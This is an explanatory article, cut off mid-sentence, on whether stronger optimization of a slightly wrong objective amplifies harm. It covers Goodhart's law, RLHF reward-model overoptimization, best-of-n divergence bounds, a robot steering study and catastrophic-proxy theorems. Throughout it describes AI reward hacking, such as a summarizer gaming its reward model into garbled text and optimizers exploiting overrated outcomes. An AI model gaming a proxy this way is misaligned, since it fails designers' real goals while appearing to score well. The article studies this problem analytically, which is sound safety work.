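# Does stronger optimization of a slightly wrong objective amplify harm?

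## The question and the ideas it needs

An optimizer is a process that searches for the options that score highest on some objective. Training algorithms for neural networks are optimizers, and so are automatic control systems and, loosely, central banks that set interest rates to steer inflation. The people who use an optimizer can seldom write down everything they care about, so they give it an approximate objective. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, have long worried that a small flaw in the approximation causes large harm once the optimizer is strong enough. Control engineers and economists encountered versions of this problem earlier. Whether the worry is justified depends on what "small" and "strong" mean, and on what counts as harm.

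In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) asked people which of two summaries of a Reddit post was better, and trained a network called a reward model to predict their answers. They then used reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to make a language model write summaries that the reward model would score highly. With light optimization, human labelers found that the summaries improved. With more, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with human judgement. By then the summaries were strangely worded and misspelled. One summary of a post about a broken fridge read "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer", and many summaries ended with some form of "pls halp".

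The pattern is older than machine learning. Governments in the 1970s tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply, because measures of money had moved together with incomes and prices. According to Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, each targeted measure soon stopped moving with them, because bankers changed their behaviour to meet the target. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an economist at the Bank of England, generalized that a pattern found in past statistics is likely to break down once policymakers use it to control the economy. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops tracking its goal once someone optimizes it.

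In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms. In the regressional variant, selecting for a high score also selects for noise in the score. In the extremal variant, very high scores occur only in unusual conditions, where the usual relationship between score and outcome fails. In the causal variant, the intervention breaks that relationship. In the adversarial variant, other agents exploit the measure for their own goals. The regressional variant need not cause harm. If the noise is normally distributed, a higher score still means a better outcome on average, though not as good as the score suggests.

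### What "amplify" can mean

The true value $V(x)$ of an outcome $x$ is what the designers care about. The proxy $U(x)$ is the objective that the optimizer works on. For the summarizer, $V$ is the quality of a summary and $U$ is the reward model's score. The error at an outcome is the difference $U(x)-V(x)$. Misspecification means any mismatch between the truth and either the proxy or a model of the world. Errors can cause harm only when they differ between outcomes, since adding ten points to every summary's score doesn't change their ranking.

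There are two ways to measure the damage. Regret is the best attainable true value minus the true value the optimizer achieves. Net harm means that true value ends up lower than it was before optimization began. Someone who says optimization amplifies an error may mean that regret grows, that net harm occurs, or that the loss grows without limit, and these claims need different evidence.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example that shows the difference between falling short of the best possible outcome and doing net harm. A world contains two good things, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, and its true value is $x+y$. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is $x$ alone. Limited resources restrict the optimizer to states where $2^x+2^y\le 20$ and neither quantity is negative. It puts everything into happiness and ends with a true value of about 4.2, when 6.6 was possible. This is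 net harm if the world started at $x=y=3$, with a true value of 6, but a slight improvement if it started at $x=y=2$, with a true value of 4.

Raising the limit of 20 gives a stronger optimizer, in the sense of one with more resources. The same arithmetic then yields:

| Resource limit | Best attainable $V$ | $V$ achieved | Regret | Change from a start of 4 | Change from a start of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
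| 20 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 2.4 | +0.2 | −1.8 |
| 80 | 10.6 | 6.3 | 4.3 | +2.3 | +0.3 |
| 320 | 14.6 | 8.3 | 6.3 | +4.3 | +2.3 |

Regret grows in every row, while a world that started at 4 never suffers net harm. For a world that started at 6, extra strength even removes the harm. Regret in this example has no upper limit, because each fourfold increase in resources adds about 4 to the best attainable value and only about 2 to the achieved one. So even unlimited regret is compatible with a world that keeps getting better. (A proxy that ignores half of what matters is hardly "slightly wrong"; the example only separates the terms.)

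Unlimited loss is more alarming when true value itself falls without a floor. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call this the infinite form of Goodhart's law. They construct a case of it in which the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of true value. They also define a weak form, where further optimization is useless, and a strong form, where it is harmful. The strong form does not always mean net harm, because true value can be falling while still above its starting point. This was true of the summarizer just after it produced its best summaries and before it produced its worst.

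*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a benign form, in which the correlation between proxy and goal fades to zero among the top-scoring outcomes only, but the goal keeps rising. A proxy can therefore stop being informative among those outcomes without becoming dangerous to optimize.

### Three measures of strength

**Selection pressure.** Many analyses start from a reference behaviour, a known and trusted distribution of actions or outputs, and ask how far optimization has moved away from it. The simplest procedure is best-of-n: draw $n$ samples from the reference and keep the one with the highest proxy score. The usual measure of the distance moved is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. If $p$ is the reference and $q$ the new distribution, it is the average log ratio between them, measured under the new one:

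$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right]$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For best-of-n the calculation is short. Rank all outputs by proxy score and give each a percentile $u$ between 0 and 1. Under the reference every percentile is equally likely; the best of $n$ samples has density $n u^{n-1}$. Averaging the logarithm of that density gives

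$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

which is about 1.4 nats at $n=10$ and about 5.9 nats at $n=1000$. In a post on the mathematics of Goodhart's law, OpenAI offers a way to read such numbers: accepting only samples from a subset of the reference costs the negative logarithm of that subset's probability. On this scale, 5.9 nats amounts to keeping only the top 1 in 370 or so.

The divergence grows with the logarithm of $n$, so best-of-n applies rather little optimization pressure for the number of samples it draws. OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached around 10 nats before true value began to fall. Best-of-n would need an $n$ of about 60,000 to reach the same divergence.

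The formula is an upper bound, though people often quote it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) show in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is accurate only when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the $n$ samples. At $n=1000$ this holds if each possible output has a probability far below one in a million, which is plausible for long texts but false for short answers. If there are two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.7 nats, however large $n$ is.

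A stricter measure is the chi-squared divergence, the variance under the reference of the ratio between the two distributions:

$$\chi^2(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}-1\right)^2\right]$$

Chi-squared divergence squares the probability ratio where KL takes its logarithm, so it increases much more when optimization makes rare outputs common. For best-of-n, again assuming repeats are unlikely, it equals $(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, which is about 4 at $n=10$ and about 499 at $n=1000$. A limit on chi-squared divergence therefore rules out shifts that a seemingly modest limit on KL would allow.

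Strong selection can turn a tiny error in the objective into a completely different result. In *Optimization Amplifies*, Scott Garrabrant imagines drawing random numbers between 0 and 1 and keeping the one farthest from 0.499. With ten draws, the winner lies near 0 or 1, and changing the reference point to 0.501 makes little difference. With an enormous number of draws, the winner is almost certainly close to 1 if the reference point is 0.499 and close to 0 if it is 0.501. Garrabrant concludes that strong optimization demands great precision. But a large change in the outcome need not mean a large loss. If the true value is the distance from 0.501 and the proxy is the distance from 0.499, an optimizer that follows the proxy to 1 ends up at the opposite end of the range from the best choice, yet it achieves a true value of 0.499 when the maximum was 0.501. It loses only 0.002 because the proxy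 never differs from the true value by more than that.

**Weight on the proxy.** A soft maximizer does not simply take the top-scoring option. It makes each option more likely the better it scores, and a number $k$ sets how much the score counts. The standard version is the Boltzmann formula:

$$q_k(x)=\frac{p(x)\,e^{kU(x)}}{\sum_y p(y)\,e^{kU(y)}}$$

At $k=0$ the reference is unchanged. If one option scores one point more than another, the formula multiplies the odds in its favor by $e^k$, which is about 2.7 at $k=1$ and about 22,000 at $k=10$. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) define a family of optimizers that includes this formula. An optimizer with power $k$ is any rule that leaves the reference unchanged at $k=0$, never lowers the expected proxy score as $k$ rises, and puts nearly all probability on the highest proxy scores as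 $k$ goes to infinity.

The Boltzmann formula also results from a common training method. Beirami and colleagues note that it maximizes expected proxy score minus a penalty of $\beta$ times the KL divergence, with $k=1/\beta$. Stiennon and colleagues varied this penalty to produce their lightly and heavily optimized summarizers. The value of $k$ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the proxy, since doubling every score has the same effect as doubling $k$. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so the scale doesn't affect it.

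**Capability.** Selection and soft maximization reweight what the reference could already produce. A more capable agent can also bring about outcomes that were previously out of reach, as the larger resource limits did in Neth's example. It may also know more about the world and so find a high-scoring plan that a weaker agent would have missed. When the set of attainable outcomes is fixed, the best attainable value is fixed too, so regret can grow only if true value falls. But if capability enlarges the set, regret can grow even while true value rises. A new AI system often has more knowledge, more ways to act and more training against its proxy, so "stronger" can mean an increase on several of these scales at once.

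None of these measures predicts how true value will respond. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) distinguish four possible curves for methods that select among a model's outputs: true value may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then recover, or fall steadily. They call the rise followed by a fall reward hacking, which means scoring well on the proxy in ways that fail the intended goal.

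### Errors about consequences

So far the mistake has been in what the optimizer values. It can just as well lie in what the optimizer expects to happen. An agent chooses actions, and it rates an action $a$ by the outcomes it predicts. Let $P(x\mid a)$ be the true probability of outcome $x$ after action $a$, and $\hat P(x\mid a)$ the probability according to the agent's model. Even if the agent has $V$ exactly right, its rating of the action is off by

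$$\sum_x\left[\hat P(x\mid a)-P(x\mid a)\right]V(x)$$

This is an error in the objective over actions, and a search over actions will exploit it just as it exploits a flawed reward. Where $V$ changes steeply, a small misprediction can produce a large error. For example, a robot arm that stops a centimetre late may do no harm, or it may hit someone's hand.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot. A control network proposed $N$ short sequences of movements, a physics simulator predicted the result of each, and the robot carried out the sequence whose predicted result scored best. The researchers kept the scoring rule fixed and corrupted only the predictions, either by adding noise of about 10 centimetres to object positions or by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

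In a task with a frying pan, raising $N$ from 5 to 75 increased the predicted score of the chosen movements from 0.119 to 0.196, but their score under accurate simulation fell from 0.004 to −0.001. Khattar and colleagues chose this task after seeing the results, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. Over all 60 tasks and all three kinds of corruption, the robot finished safely in 43.8% of episodes with a single sample and in 47.0% with 75. A perfect simulator would have raised this to 49.8%. Overall, faulty predictions eliminated about half of the possible gain but did no net harm.

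Khattar and colleagues also tried a stricter rule that accepted only movements the simulator predicted to be safe, but the search still found the simulator's mistakes. Under position noise, the number of decisions where this rule picked an unsafe movement rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75.

This is why control theory and economics bear on the question. An engineer designs a controller from a simplified model of an aircraft or a motor, and an economist computes the best policy from an estimated model of the economy. Both usually treat the goal as known and the model as uncertain, but their results about acting on a wrong model also apply to maximizing a wrong objective over actions. In his 1976 critique, which is closely related to Goodhart's law, the economist Robert Lucas described one such model error, in which relationships estimated from past data may fail once policy changes.

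An error in the model of the world is easier to detect than an error in the objective. A controller that observes where the aircraft goes can compare that with the prediction and correct itself. If an optimizer has a perfect model of the world but a wrong proxy, its scores match its predictions and give no sign of the mistake.

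## How errors grow when they are small everywhere or small on average

A slightly wrong proxy may have only a small error at every outcome, in which case the regret is also small, no matter how strong the optimizer is. Or its error may be small only on average, with large errors at a few outcomes. A stronger optimizer can then do more damage, because it can concentrate on those outcomes.

The error at outcome $x$ is $\Delta(x)=U(x)-V(x)$, which is positive when the proxy's score for that outcome is too high. As before, $p$ is the reference behaviour and $q$ is the distribution after optimization.

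### An error that is small everywhere

Suppose that the error is never larger than $e$ in either direction. Let $x^*$ be the outcome with the highest true value and $\hat x$ the one with the highest proxy score. Then

$$V(\hat x)\;\ge\;U(\hat x)-e\;\ge\;U(x^*)-e\;\ge\;V(x^*)-2e$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because $\hat x$ scores highest. So regret is at most $2e$, or 0.02 when $e=0.01$. This bound holds however many outcomes the optimizer searches. It also holds for a more capable optimizer, as long as the error stays within $e$ at the outcomes it can newly reach.

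The limit can't be improved. If two options have true values of 0.51 and 0.49 and the proxy rates both at 0.50, the optimizer may pick the worse one and lose the full 0.02.

Weak optimization risks less than this. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that best-of-n selection can shift the mean of such an error by at most $2e$ times the share of probability that selection moves. With two samples, that share is a quarter, so the mean error can rise by at most $e/2$.

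A more general result separates overrating from underrating. In *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020), Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare prove that

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\left[\max_x V(x)-\max_x U(x)\right]+\max_x\left[U(x)-V(x)\right]$$

A proxy can badly underrate almost every outcome and still cause no regret, as long as it scores one of the best outcomes correctly and overrates nothing. But a single large overestimate can cause high regret, because the optimizer will choose the overrated outcome.

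### Errors measured under the reference

Designers usually learn about a proxy's errors from outcomes that the reference produces, but they need to know how large the error becomes once optimization has changed $p$ into $q$. A limit on the mean error under $q$ also limits net harm. Optimization doesn't lower the average proxy score, so if average true value falls below its level under the reference, the average error must have risen by at least as much.

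The tightest of these limits requires knowledge of the error's tails. Suppose that the error averages zero under the reference and is sub-Gaussian with scale $s$. Roughly, this means that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$. Formally, $\mathbb{E}_p[\exp(t\Delta)]\le\exp(t^2s^2/2)$ for every number $t$. Since the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, any $t>0$ gives

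$$\frac{t^2s^2}{2}\;\ge\;\log\mathbb{E}_p\left[e^{t\Delta}\right]\;\ge\;\log\mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{p}{q}\,e^{t\Delta}\right]\;\ge\;t\,\mathbb{E}_q[\Delta]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)$$

Dividing by $t$ and choosing $t=\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}/s$, which makes the result as tight as possible, leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\Delta]\;\le\;s\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)}$$

An early version of this KL bound comes from statistics. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) describes a scientist who correlates 2,000 genes with weight loss and reports the strongest correlation. Even if no gene matters, that correlation will look impressive because the scientist has selected for noise. Russo and Zou show that the bound is nearly exact for the largest of many independent normal errors. With 1,000 errors, the largest averages about $3.24s$, and the KL bound for best-of-1000 is $3.44s$.

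The KL bound depends on how heavy the tails of the error distribution are. If they are as heavy as an exponential distribution's, Mroueh's version has an extra term proportional to the KL divergence. For heavy-tailed errors, no bound of this kind holds.

Often the designers know only a typical size for the error. Let $w(x)=q(x)/p(x)$ be the density ratio, which measures how many times more common optimization has made an outcome. An average under $q$ is the same as an average under $p$ with each outcome weighted by $w$. If the root-mean-square error under the reference is $e$, then the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the root-mean-squares, gives

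$$\mathbb{E}_q|\Delta|=\mathbb{E}_p\left[w|\Delta|\right]\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p[w^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_p[\Delta^2]}=e\sqrt{1+\chi^2(q\,\|\,p)}$$

The last step uses the definition of chi-squared divergence as the variance of $w$, whose average is 1.

If the designers know only that the mean absolute error is $e$, the best they can do is replace every weight by the largest one:

$$\mathbb{E}_q|\Delta|=\mathbb{E}_p\left[w|\Delta|\right]\;\le\;e\,\max_x\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

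For best-of-n, the largest ratio is at most $n$. The procedure can return an outcome only if at least one of its $n$ draws produces it, and the probability that this happens is at most $n$ times the probability in a single draw.

The table compares the four guarantees for best-of-n, with $e$ or $s$ equal to 0.01 in every row.

| Assumption about the error | Guarantee | Growth with $n$ | $n=10$ | $n=1000$ | $n=1{,}000{,}000$ |
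|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most $e$ at every outcome | Regret at most $2e$ | None | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Sub-Gaussian with scale $s$ | Mean error at most $s\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ | About $s\sqrt{2\log n}$ | 0.017 | 0.034 | 0.051 |
| Root-mean-square $e$ | Mean absolute error at most $e\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$ | About $e\sqrt{n/2}$ | 0.023 | 0.22 | 7.1 |
| Mean absolute value $e$ | Mean absolute error at most $e$ times the largest density ratio | $en$ | 0.1 | 10 | 10,000 |

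The entries hold even where outputs are likely to repeat among the samples, because the best-of-n divergence formulas are upper bounds.

If the proxy and the true value both lie between 0 and 1, no error can exceed 1, so any entry above 1 provides no guarantee. The density-ratio bound reaches 1 at $n=100$ and the chi-squared bound at about $n=20{,}000$.

Other assumptions fall between errors that are small everywhere and errors that are small on average. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) defines a measure of error with an adjustable parameter. At zero the measure equals the mean square error, and as the parameter grows it approaches the square of the largest error anywhere. It also becomes harder to estimate from samples, because a few rare errors increasingly dominate the average. The paper's upper bound on the regret of best-of-n uses the largest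 error and stays finite however many samples the procedure draws. With unlimited samples, though, the simple argument for $2e$ gives a bound at least as tight.

### Why an average says so little

Best-of-n can come close to the guarantee of 10 from an average error of 0.01, so a more careful proof could not improve it much. Suppose that outcomes are ranked by proxy score and that the proxy is exactly right except in the top 1/$n$, where it overrates every outcome by $ne$. The mean absolute error is then $(1/n)\times ne=e$, as the assumption requires.

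If the proxy's average error is $e=0.01$ and all of it falls in the top thousandth of outcomes, the proxy overrates each of those outcomes by 10. Best-of-$n$ with $n=1000$ has about a 63% chance of drawing at least one of them and so selecting one, which makes the mean error after selection about 6.3. If the same average error is concentrated in the top 1 in 100,000, the proxy overrates each of those outcomes by 1,000, and the mean error after selection rises to 9.95.

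Knowing the root-mean-square error helps because squaring gives such concentrated errors more weight. In the first of these constructions, the root-mean-square error is 0.32, about thirty times the mean absolute error, so the chi-squared bound is 7.1 rather than 0.22.

The same construction works on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose the top 1% of outcomes by proxy score all score 1 but are worth 0, and the proxy is right about the other 99%. The average error is again 0.01. Best-of-10 picks a worthless outcome about 10% of the time, best-of-100 about 63%, and best-of-1000 almost always.

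The chi-squared bound is also nearly tight in the worst case. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), Huang, Block and colleagues construct problems in which the regret of best-of-n grows like $e\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors. The regret comes from outputs that are rare under the reference and overrated by the proxy.

They also derive an upper limit on regret. This takes more than a limit on overrating, since the reference may seldom produce the best outputs. Without constants and logarithms, and with true values between 0 and 1, their limit is

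$$\frac{C}{n}+e\sqrt n$$

Here $C$ is 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of the ideal behaviour from the reference, so it is large when good outputs are rare. Drawing more samples shrinks the first term, because the candidates are more likely to include a good output, but it also exposes more of the proxy's errors. For $C=10$ and $e=0.01$, the best choice is around 100 samples, where each term is about 0.1. Even with the best $n$, then, the guaranteed regret is about 20 times the typical error. Huang and colleagues prove that this can't be improved much in general for best-of-n, whose worst-case regret falls only in proportion to $e^{2/3}$ as $e$ shrinks.

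### What tests can establish

People usually check a proxy by comparing it with careful human judgement on a sample of ordinary outputs, which measures the average error under the reference distribution. This check can support the assumptions behind the chi-squared and density-ratio bounds, but not the claim that the error is small everywhere.

Suppose that the reference writes one kind of worthless answer once in 100,000 attempts, and that the proxy gives such answers the highest score. A test on 10,000 ordinary answers will miss the flaw about 90% of the time. Testers would need about 300,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. Yet best-of-1000 would return such an answer about once in every 100 uses, and a stronger optimizer could produce almost nothing else. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, likewise warns that when AI systems grade other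 AI systems, a class of mistakes may be too rare to affect the grader's measured accuracy and still dominate what an optimizer produces.

More data of the same kind may not help. Buckman and colleagues study agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded experience, and give an example in which virtually unlimited data from a nearly optimal policy (a complete rule for acting) still leads to poor results. The data show how good that policy is, but the agent can still overrate others. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), who build a training penalty from chi-squared divergence in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, note that the data don't constrain the error at all on outcomes the reference never reaches. When a more capable agent reaches outcomes that the reference could not, the KL divergence, the chi-squared divergence and the density ratio are all infinite,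 so none of the averages limits what happens.

The uniform bound can be established when there are few enough options to check each one, or when a mathematical proof covers them all. An engineer choosing among five valve settings can measure all five, but nobody can check every possible page of text. Cross and colleagues prove that disagreement about a single outcome can be enough to allow the worst result.

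### Whether the worst case is typical

One may object that all four bounds only limit what could happen and predict nothing. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, all truly worth 0, of which the proxy rates the second at 1. Shifting most of the probability to the first output produces a KL divergence of 0.28 from the reference and lowers the mean error from 0.33 to 0.15. A much smaller shift towards the second output, with a divergence of 0.013, raises the mean error to 0.40. Distance from the reference is therefore a poor measure of damage. But no optimizer of this proxy would choose the larger shift, because it lowers the proxy score, so the example doesn't show that optimization is likely to avoid overrated outcomes.

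Typical results fall further below some bounds than others. Under the uniform bound, regret can range from zero to $2e$. It reaches $2e$ only if the proxy scores the best outcome $e$ too low and the chosen one $e$ too high.

The KL bound is nearly exact when candidates differ only in their error. Usually their true value varies too. Suppose true value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the error is independent of it with a standard deviation of 0.01. Best-of-1000 selection then raises true value by about 0.32 and the mean error by about 0.003, a tenth of what the bound allows.

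The inequality behind the KL bound limits benefits as well as errors. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, apply it to true value, which can rise by at most its own scale times $\sqrt{2D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. They add a second limit for proxies learned from human comparisons. In their model, $M$ comparisons can support gains up to a divergence of at most about $\log(2M)$, which is 13 nats for 300,000 comparisons. Optimizing further can't increase the guaranteed benefit, and doubling the data raises this limit by only 0.7 nats.

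They tested the resulting formula with a large reward model in place of human judges and smaller models as proxies. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the measured gains. So the square-root form can describe the actual size of a gain as well as its upper limit, at least for gains in true value in this kind of experiment.

The chi-squared and density-ratio bounds hold wherever the errors occur. If large errors were no more common among high-scoring outcomes than elsewhere, the mean absolute error would stay at $e$ for any $n$. That assumption is optimistic, because an outcome can score highly by being overrated.

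Another of Wahi's examples has five outputs. The proxy is off by at most 0.1 on the three common ones, but it badly overrates two poor outputs that the reference produces 3.5% and 0.5% of the time. The mean absolute error is 0.05. Best-of-8 sampling raises it to 0.22, close to the chi-squared bound of 0.26, yet true value rises from 0.31 to 0.68. With 100 samples, true value falls to 0.29, slightly below where it began, and with 1,000 it falls to 0.10. Even an accurate limit on the error is not enough to determine whether optimization helps, because that also depends on how many good outcomes the search finds.

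Buckman and colleagues argue that agents learning from a fixed set of data typically perform close to the worst case. Bad policies vastly outnumber good ones, and the data are too sparse to rate most of them reliably. Some bad policies will therefore receive high estimates by chance, and an agent that uses its estimates without correction will probably choose one. In support, they cite frequent overestimation in deep reinforcement learning, which tends to accompany poor performance.

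This is plausible when an optimizer searches far more policies than its data cover. It is less plausible when the optimizer picks from a few dozen proposals by a competent reference policy, as in Khattar and colleagues' robot experiments, where a wider search did no net harm.

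## How rare errors and limited information can allow the worst outcome

A limit on the proxy's average error can't stop a strong enough optimizer from reaching the worst outcome. Cross and colleagues work out how little disagreement between proxy and true value this takes. They call a proxy catastrophic if every optimizer in their family, which includes the Boltzmann formula, drives expected true value down to that of the worst outcome as its power $k$ grows without limit. This must hold for any starting distribution that gives every outcome some chance. In the informal post *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* (2026), Cross interprets the requirement that every optimizer fail as letting the designers influence which optimizer the AI uses, which should work in their favour.

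### One wrong score

Suppose that the world has $|X|$ possible states with true values between 0 and 1, and that training guarantees only that the proxy is wrong about at most a fraction $\delta$ of them. If no state is perfect, with a value of 1, and the states are not all equally good, a catastrophic proxy exists exactly when

$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{1}{|X|}$$

In the proof, the proxy must be exact below $1/|X|$, because an error at even one state would break the guarantee. At $1/|X|$, the guarantee allows one error, so the proxy can give the worst state a score of 1. No other state scores as high, so every optimizer in the family ends up at that state.

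The threshold is higher when people regard many states as perfect. If the proxy scores even one perfect state correctly, that state has the highest possible score and some optimizer will choose it. A catastrophic proxy must therefore be wrong about all $m$ perfect states and a worst state, which raises the threshold to $(m+1)/|X|$, provided that true value takes at least three different levels. In a world of a million states, the threshold is about 0.1% if 1,000 of them are perfect, compared with 0.0001% if none are. This is partly an effect of the strict definition. A proxy that gives a perfect score to 1,000 perfect states and one worthless state isn't catastrophic, but an optimizer could still pick the worthless state.

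Cross and colleagues illustrate the result with a railway junction where an AI system controls two switches. Letting both trains go straight is worth 0.9. Turning only one causes a delay and is worth 0.7 or 0.4, depending on the train. If both turn, they crash, which is worth 0. A proxy that scores the first three settings correctly but gives the crash a 1 is wrong about only one of the four settings, yet a strong optimizer that follows it will crash the trains. Twenty switches would have about a million settings, and one wrong score would be enough to produce the worst outcome.

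The theorem concerns unlimited power. At lower power, the result depends on how often the reference behaviour would cause the crash. Applying the Boltzmann formula to the junction gives these expected true values:

| Power $k$ | All four settings equally likely at first | Crash has a chance of one in a million at first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.84 |
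| 150 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

When the crash is rare at first, optimization raises true value almost to its maximum and then destroys nearly all of it. An engineer who tested the system up to $k=50$ would have seen only improvement.

### Spikes in a continuous world

Cross and colleagues also examine whether the finite result depends on having separate states whose scores can change independently. They consider a world described by $d$ numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Both true value and proxy are continuous and range from 0 to 1. The training guarantee now includes a tolerance $\tau$. If testers sample states at random, the probability of finding an error larger than $\tau$ is below $\delta$.

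However small $\tau$ and $\delta$ are, a catastrophic proxy exists for every true value function. One such proxy is a copy of the true value with its highest and lowest values trimmed by at most $\tau/2$, which stays within the tolerance, and with two spikes added. The first spike rises to 1 at a state whose true value is 0, and because of the trimming, no other state scores as high. The second drops to 0 at another state, which restores the full range. Both spikes are so thin that the probability of sampling a state inside them is below $\delta$. As power grows, any optimizer in the family concentrates on the tip of the upward spike, where true value is close to 0.

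This works only if the sampling spreads its probability over the space. If testers always checked the single worst state, no proxy could be fully catastrophic, though one could still bring true value arbitrarily close to the minimum. Cross and colleagues also prove a version for proxies that include everything people value but trade those things off at the wrong rates.

### When smoothness prevents spikes

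Real proxies may be too smooth to have such thin spikes. The following derivation, which is not in Cross and colleagues' work, shows how much this helps. Suppose that moving every coordinate by at most $t$ changes neither $U$ nor $V$ by more than $Lt$. The error $U-V$ then changes by at most $2Lt$. If the error has size $h$ at some state, and $h$ is larger than $\tau$, it stays above $\tau$ at every state whose coordinates all lie within

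$$r=\frac{h-\tau}{2L}$$

of that state's. Even when the state is in a corner of the space, these neighbours fill a cube of side $r$, with volume $r^d$. If testers sample uniformly, that volume can't exceed $\delta$. Hence $r\le\delta^{1/d}$, and

$$\max_x|U(x)-V(x)|\;\le\;\tau+2L\,\delta^{1/d}$$

A low enough disagreement rate therefore limits the error everywhere, and regret is at most twice that limit, however strong the optimizer is. But the exponent $1/d$ makes the limit looser as dimensions are added. The table assumes a tolerance of 0.01 and $L=1$, the smallest $L$ that still lets values range from 0 to 1.

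| Dimensions | Largest possible error if $\delta$ is one in a million | $\delta$ needed to keep every error below 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 1 in 400 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 1 in 8,000 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 1 in 64 million |
| 10 | 0.51 | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 20 | No useful limit | 1 in $10^{26}$ |

To establish the required rate with 95% confidence, testers would have to check about 24,000 states in three dimensions and 30 trillion in ten, and find no errors above the tolerance.

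A better proof could not rule out the worst outcome in the 20-dimensional case, because there is a counterexample. In it, the true value of a state is its largest coordinate, so the worst state is the corner where all coordinates are 0. The proxy equals 1 minus the true value where every coordinate is below one half, and equals the true value everywhere else. The proxy never changes faster than the true value does. In 20 dimensions the two disagree on less than a millionth of the space, yet the proxy gives the worst corner the maximum score. Lowering the other top scores by 0.01 makes that corner the proxy's only maximum.

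The bound depends on the number of features that affect the two functions, which may be far smaller than the number in the world. If both functions depend on the same three features, the three-dimensional bound applies however many atoms there are. But a learned proxy may respond to features that people don't care about. Testers also seldom sample the whole space evenly, and some choices, like the railway switches, have no smooth path between them. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* concedes that a limit on the largest error anywhere would exclude the worst proxies, but Cross doubts that anyone could guarantee such a limit, since a small local change can break it. In low dimensions, smoothness would make the guarantee feasible.

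### How likely a ruinous error is

All of these constructions put an error where it does the most damage. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their spiked proxy is not natural and that they prove only that catastrophic proxies exist. To say how often training would produce one, they would need a probability for each proxy. One way to assign these probabilities is a simplicity prior, which gives a function a higher probability if a shorter program can compute it. But the length of a program depends on the programming language. The follow-up post *The probability of an event under a simplicity prior* explains that the choice of language can make the probability of catastrophe arbitrarily large or small.

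As a rough model, suppose that a world has a million states, the best of them worth 0.9, and that the proxy is wrong about 100 states picked at random. Each wrong score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that the single worst state is among those 100 is only 1 in 10,000. But about ten of the wrong scores will be above 0.9, and the chance that none will be is about 1 in 38,000. A strong optimizer will therefore almost certainly choose an overrated state. Because that state is in effect picked at random, the worst outcome is unlikely, and the damage depends on what a typical state is worth.

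### How much a safe objective must convey

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue that blind optimization typically turns out far worse than blind action. They consider objectives that score outcomes rather than actions. Training a system to imitate people, for example, scores actions. They define contemporary value as the best expected true value of a policy chosen with no information about the world or the designers' wishes. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. Primordial value is the best expected true value from perfectly maximizing an objective that contains no such information. A superintelligent robot that maximized a random function of its camera images might rearrange the world to produce the highest-scoring picture.

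Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold $v^\dagger$ between these two values. This is a milder standard than Cross and colleagues', which requires the worst possible outcome. They then ask how many bits of information about the true value a proxy must contain to keep a highly capable agent above the threshold. Their answer is

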